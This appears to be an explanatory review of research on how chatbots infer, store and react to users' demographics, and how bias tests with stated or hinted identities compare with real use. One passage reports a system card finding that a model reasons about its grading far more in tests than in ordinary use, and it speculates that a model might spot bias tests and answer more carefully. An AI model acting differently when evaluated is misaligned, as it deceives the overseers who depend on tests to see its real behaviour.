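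Some simulated users stated their identity at the start and then mentioned things stereotypical of a different group. The statement usually weakened the effect of the stereotypes but did not always override it. For several groups, including non-binary and White users, Gemma's probe predicted the group the stereotypes suggested in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. If a user corrects a chatbot's assumption only once, at the start of a chat, the correction may not last.

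In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, where GPT-4o wrote the matched dialogues, film recommendations changed more when the hints had a larger effect on the model's activations. The size of that effect is

*s* = ‖*A*(hints) − *A*(neutral)‖ / ‖*A*(request alone)‖,

where *A* is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes at the end of the request, and ‖ ‖ is the length of that list as a vector. To find the layers that matter, the researchers copied activations from the version with hints into the neutral version, one layer at a time, and checked whether the model's predictions for the next word moved towards those of the version with hints.

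Removing the difference from the activations tests whether it causes the change. In dialogues that hinted at both race and age, removing it exactly lowered the share of race-associated films that Qwen3-8B recommended by 6 percentage points, about the same as an instruction to ignore race (5 points). Subtracting four times as much lowered the share by 13 points. The researchers also calculated the difference using dialogues that state the group outright. In eight of nine comparisons, removing this version affected the films less than removing the version calculated from hints. The hint-based version had an advantage because the films were recommended in response to hints, but stating a race and hinting at it evidently don't affect the activations in exactly the same way.

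The change in films may still come from the subject matter of the hints, since a hint about a hobby also introduces a topic. The paper acknowledges this possibility, citing the 2026 study on topics.

### Do written conversations exaggerate?

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested whether probes trained on written cues also work on other conversations. They trained one set of probes on prompts that opened with a cue, in the manner of the 2025 templates, and another on conversations without added cues. They tested both sets on both kinds of text, using three small models. A score of 1 is perfect:

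| Probes trained on … | Score on prompts with written cues | Score on conversations without added cues |
|---|---|---|
| prompts with written cues | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.39 to 0.43 |
| conversations without added cues | 0.58 to 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.72 |

A probe that is almost perfect on written cues can fail on most other conversations, so the high scores in earlier work partly reflect how easy the cues were. The second column scores probes against the model's own multiple-choice guess about the user, which may be wrong, so it doesn't measure how well the models identify people. Only five of the 13 attributes are demographic, and the data combine real chats with a slightly larger number of adversarial prompts designed to get around safety training.

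Written conversations contain far more hints than most real ones. A real user who mentions liking miso soup rarely mentions five more things that fit the same stereotype. A language model that writes the conversation may distort it further. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, with answers from models that played the respondents. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. A model that writes the part of a Black or elderly chatbot user may well exaggerate in the same way, although the study didn't test this.

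So written conversations probably exaggerate how well a model can recognise its users, much as outright statements do, but that doesn't mean they exaggerate differences in advice. In the experiment by Weeber and colleagues, the average group gap was no larger with machine-written conversations (0.4 points) than with human ones (0.6). The strongest results for written conversations come from open-ended tasks, such as recommending films and writing stories. Unlike a yes/no question about a headache, these tasks leave room for a model to use whatever it associates with a group. None of these studies tried the same tasks after real chats.

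### Paid participants and unrelated questions

Chats collected in a study differ somewhat from chats in ordinary life. The participants in both datasets were paid, and the organisers influenced what most of them discussed. In PRISM, 61% of the chats followed an instruction to talk about values or something controversial. People who choose their own subjects might differ more in what they discuss, which would widen any gap that topics cause. Or they might mostly ask about everyday tasks that hardly affect later advice.

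The advice questions also didn't arise in the chats. For example, a participant in Europe who has been talking about pets then asks about a landlord in Birmingham, Alabama. In ordinary use, a question about salary would more often follow a discussion of the job, and the model could reasonably use what the user had said. The test can't measure how much an unrelated topic would matter when relevant information is also available. It also gives every user the same wording for the final question, which removes any signal from their own phrasing.

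Finally, each test uses one short chat, averaging 3.4 turns in PRISM. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations has much more information about a user, and might infer demographics that it could not infer from a single chat.

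## How often users state who they are, and what deployed chatbots do with it

Weeber and colleagues warn that tests which state a user's demographics may overestimate how much chatbots adapt to their users, partly because people rarely state their demographics in ordinary use. Whether that is right depends on how often a chatbot has such a statement available when it answers. A chatbot with memory may keep a statement for months, so it could have one available for many answers even if few messages contain one.

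### Stated demographics in chat logs

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how often users state their age, gender or race in WildChat and LMSYS, two public collections of chats that researchers often use. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, ran a detector of personal identifiers on samples of WildChat and found them in more than 70% of queries. Most were names of people and organisations, and some of the people were probably fictional, since names were especially common in requests for stories and role-play. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often users describe themselves.

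The best available figures come from Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. Paid participants in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories up to February 2026, a total of 1.24 million messages. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information and sorted them into 20 categories. Multiplying each category's share by 34.5% gives its share of all messages:

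| What the message reveals | Share of flagged messages | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Family life and relationships | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Religion | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Ethnicity and citizenship | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Age | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Gender | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.1% | 0.04% |

By this count, users mention their work or studies 17 times as often as their age, and hardly ever mention their gender. The shares of all 20 categories add up to 100%, which suggests that each message counts in only one. "I'm 34 and my knee hurts" may therefore appear under health and not age, so the true rates for age and gender are probably higher. The sorting is also loose, since most of the flagged messages are about work, habits, moods and places, although the instructions were to flag demographic statements.

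People seem to mention their demographics more when they ask about health. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used the same donated histories and found personal health information in 21.3% of 179,057 conversations. In about 40% of those, or about 8% of all conversations, the main disclosure was the user's age, gender or occupation, given as context for a health or fitness question. The conversations average six user messages, so if 0.5% of messages mention age, at most 3% of conversations do. Much of the 8% must then be occupation, unless the two studies classified the same statements differently.

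A rate per message also makes disclosure look rarer than it is per person. The median donor sent 427 messages. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of mentioning the donor's age, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.995⁴²⁷ ≈ 88%.

At a 0.1% chance per message, 35% of users would have stated their gender at least once. The real shares are probably lower, because some people disclose repeatedly and others never do. Still, a majority of regular users may well have told ChatGPT their age at some point.

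### What the chatbot keeps

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved on 80 regular users, most of them in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these memories without being asked. Of all the memories, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and ChatGPT had stored a name for 63% of the users.

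Zaman and Hoque found much the same in 7,051 memories from 766 users. ChatGPT had saved 95% of these memories without being asked. Their classifier put 1,805 of them, about a quarter, in the category for age, gender or occupation in a health context. This figure is uncertain because the classifier labeled 2,899 memories as disclosing health information but only 1,291 as carrying any privacy risk.

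Saving a statement can greatly increase the number of answers it affects. The median donor had 75 conversations. If a donor with that many mentions their age in the tenth and ChatGPT saves it, the age is available in that conversation and the 65 after it, although a count of disclosures would include only one. Custom instructions, a profile that users write once and ChatGPT receives in every chat, can make the age available from the first conversation. A user who writes "I'm 60" there to get better exercise plans also gives ChatGPT their age whenever they later ask about blurred vision or a salary.

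OpenAI's policy probably makes ChatGPT save a user's race less often than a name or age. As Dash and colleagues describe it, the policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information such as race, religion or health unless the user asks, so it should not save the line that Tonneau and colleagues used, "User is a Black male", without such a request. ChatGPT does not always follow this policy. In Dash and colleagues' data, 7% of the memories contained information that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health.

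Long histories also give a model more to infer from. Zaman and Garimella removed every message that Llama had flagged as a self-description, then asked Llama to guess each person's gender and age group from the rest. Judging by the published scores, it got gender right for 76% of people, while always answering "male" would have been right for 66%. It got age group right for 52%, compared with 40% for always naming the largest group. Llama did better on age than Kimi K2.6 did from the single PRISM chats, though the two tests used different models and people.

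The errors were very uneven across groups. Llama correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Its explanations often treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and current interests as a sign that the user was young. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation could therefore have strong indirect evidence pointing to the wrong group.

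All these data predate Dreaming, a new form of memory that OpenAI announced in 2026, which combines information from many conversations in the background. Dreaming may make it harder to separate what users stated from what the system inferred.

### Do test statements resemble real ones?

Some tests use statements that hardly anyone would write. A template such as "I identify as …" works for gender, but with an age it becomes "I identify as 27 years old". A model may react to the odd wording as well as to the age.

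The more serious objection is that researchers who test for bias choose questions to which the user's identity makes no difference. Zaman and Hoque give examples of real messages with the identifying details changed, and one begins "As a 68-year-old retired woman, what are some low-impact exercises". She mentions her age because it affects the answer. If models treat an irrelevant statement of identity as a request for a tailored answer, as Weeber and colleagues suggest, the tests partly measure how models respond to requests to tailor answers to irrelevant details, which real users rarely make.

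But people do state irrelevant demographics, even in some of the researchers' own material. Posts on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" often give the writer's age and gender in a tag such as "(23F)", whether or not it matters to the quarrel. Weeber and colleagues removed these tags before adding their own cues, which made sense because a post tagged "(23F)" would contradict a prompt that called the user a man. But this replaced a form of statement that people use with one that they probably use less. Editing the tag itself, from "(23F)" to "(23M)" or "(60F)", would test a stated cue in its natural form. A model would also have less reason to take the tag as a request, because it is a convention of the forum.

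Memory weakens the objection further. Once a chatbot saves a user's age, the age accompanies every later question, relevant or not, without the user choosing to mention it again. Irrelevant statements are therefore ordinary in the prompts of a chatbot with memory.

Weeber and colleagues also limited the human conversations in the same experiment to chats without explicit mentions of demographics. This was necessary to keep the cues separate, but it makes the conversations less representative than they look, because the results apply only to users who have not stated their demographics.

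### Overstated for whom?

A test with realistic wording directly measures how a chatbot treats people who state their age, however few of them there are. Even a small share can be many people. If 5% of 100 million users state their age, that is five million people.

If we want the average effect on all users, rarity matters a great deal. Take the gap in medical advice between the oldest and youngest users, which was 13.1 points with a stated age and 0.3 points after a real conversation. If a share *d* of users in both age groups disclose their age, the average gap is

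13.1*d* + 0.3(1 − *d*) = 0.3 + 12.8*d*.

If we assume that 5% of users disclose their demographics, the gap for all users is 0.94 points. Reporting it as 13.1 points would overstate it by a factor of 14.

The result depends heavily on *d*, and the chat logs support very different values:

| Share of medical questions asked with a stated age | Where the share comes from | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
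| 0.5% | Messages of any kind that mention age | 0.4 |
| 5% | Assumed | 0.9 |
| 40% | Conversations with health information in which the main disclosure is age, gender or occupation | 5.4 |

The first share is too low for this purpose, because people mention their age more often in questions about health than in requests for computer code. The last is probably too high, because it includes occupation. Neither counts statements in memory. If 5% of users state their age in the message and another 30% have it in memory, we can treat memory like a statement in the system prompt, for which Weeber and colleagues found a gap of 10.5 points. The average is then

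0.05 × 13.1 + 0.30 × 10.5 + 0.65 × 0.3 ≈ 4.0 points.

The 30% is invented, but the example shows that memory could affect the average more than what users type in the current chat does. The 0.3 could also be too low for a chatbot that can make inferences from months of conversation.

These calculations assume that both groups disclose equally often, but they may not. In the data from Zaman and Hoque, age, gender or occupation was the main health disclosure in about 11% of women's conversations and 7% of men's. If any such statement made a model 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a doctor, whoever made it, there would be no gap between women and men who disclose, so comparing a stated woman with a stated man would find none. But across all users, the average would rise by 1.1 points for women and 0.7 for men, a gap of 0.4 points.

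### Tests of deployed chatbots

Few studies have tested how deployed chatbots respond when users state their demographics. One exception, the study of LGBTQIA+ identities in ChatGPT 5.3, used the app and found that stating an identity changed how often the chatbot mentioned identity far more than it changed the advice. Companies' own tests have focused on names.

The largest of those is the 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took 1.1 million real English prompts from paying users, mostly from late 2023, and had six models answer them for users with different first names. A language model then judged whether a pair of answers fitted a harmful stereotype. In one example, a user asks for simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering.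 Suggesting education projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man would fit such a stereotype.

Such pairs also arise by chance. If women and men both get education projects half the time, a quarter of random pairs will fit the stereotype and another quarter will reverse it. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

harm = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it).

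In this example, the result is zero. For random prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1%. It was highest for open-ended tasks. The rate exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, but the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Accuracy, clarity and other measures of quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. Human raters agreed well with the language model about gender stereotypes but less well about racial ones, so the results for race are less certain.

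The study also compared storing the name in memory with storing it in custom instructions. Bias scores under the two methods correlated at 0.97, which suggests that the storage method made little difference. The models are now obsolete, but few other studies have used real prompts on this scale. Because the study compares names with other names, it does not show how answers differ when ChatGPT has no name or when the user states a gender or race.

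OpenAI still uses a version of this test. In its 2026 system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes conversations that open with "Hi, I'm [NAME]" and continue with a request such as writing a fairytale. The test has more than 600 prompts and compares typically male names with typically female ones. OpenAI chose prompts on which an older model was often biased. To estimate the bias in ordinary use, it divides the score by ten, which assumes that ordinary prompts produce a tenth as much bias. The test doesn't cover race, age or a stated gender.

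The same system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasons about how it will be graded far more often in some tests than in simulated ordinary use. A model might therefore also recognise a bare identity statement as a bias test and answer more carefully, but there seems to be no direct evidence of this.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing real users with stated profiles. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, divided evenly among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants pasted 13 questions into their own accounts. Nine asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, two came from a medical exam and two were about ethics. The researchers also put the questions to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, under three conditions: with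 no user information, after someone else's chat, and with a stated profile.

Tests with no user information greatly understated how varied the models' recommendations were for real users. When asked for five companies the user might like, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in those tests but only 35% of the time for real users. Stated profiles usually produced the most variety, so tests that used them tended to overstate the variety real users saw.

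This is only loosely related to stating one's age or race. A profile might describe a mayor who wants better public health in the village and add that the user is retired with eight grandchildren. Such random combinations are probably more diverse than 800 American survey participants, which alone could explain the extra variety. The measure also pools all users, and answers can vary greatly from person to person even if they don't differ on average between Black and White users.

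User information was not the only difference between the real accounts and the bare models. The apps may also add their own instructions or use the person's location, which would matter for questions about restaurants. Half of those who started the survey did not finish it. Of the 32 shared chats that Wang and colleagues could check, four contained earlier conversation, although the instructions asked for a new chat each time.

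Stated profiles had the larger effect on some outcomes, but not on answers to exam questions. The researchers gave the models 514 exam questions, ten times without user information, ten times with different earlier chats and ten times with different profiles. With earlier chats, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that it had not given without user information on 23% of the questions, compared with 13% with profiles. For Gemini, the figures were 25% and 22%. Part of each figure is noise, because ten more runs without user information would also have produced some new answers.

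Age is one attribute for which a current product changes its answers on purpose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model applies stricter limits to users known or predicted to be under 18. The limits cover subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and dangerous activities, and rule out romantic role-play. A large shift after a user says "I'm 15" would show that this protection works. Because the limits can be triggered by a prediction alone, answers can also change for a teenager who never mentions their age, or for an adult mistaken for a teenager.
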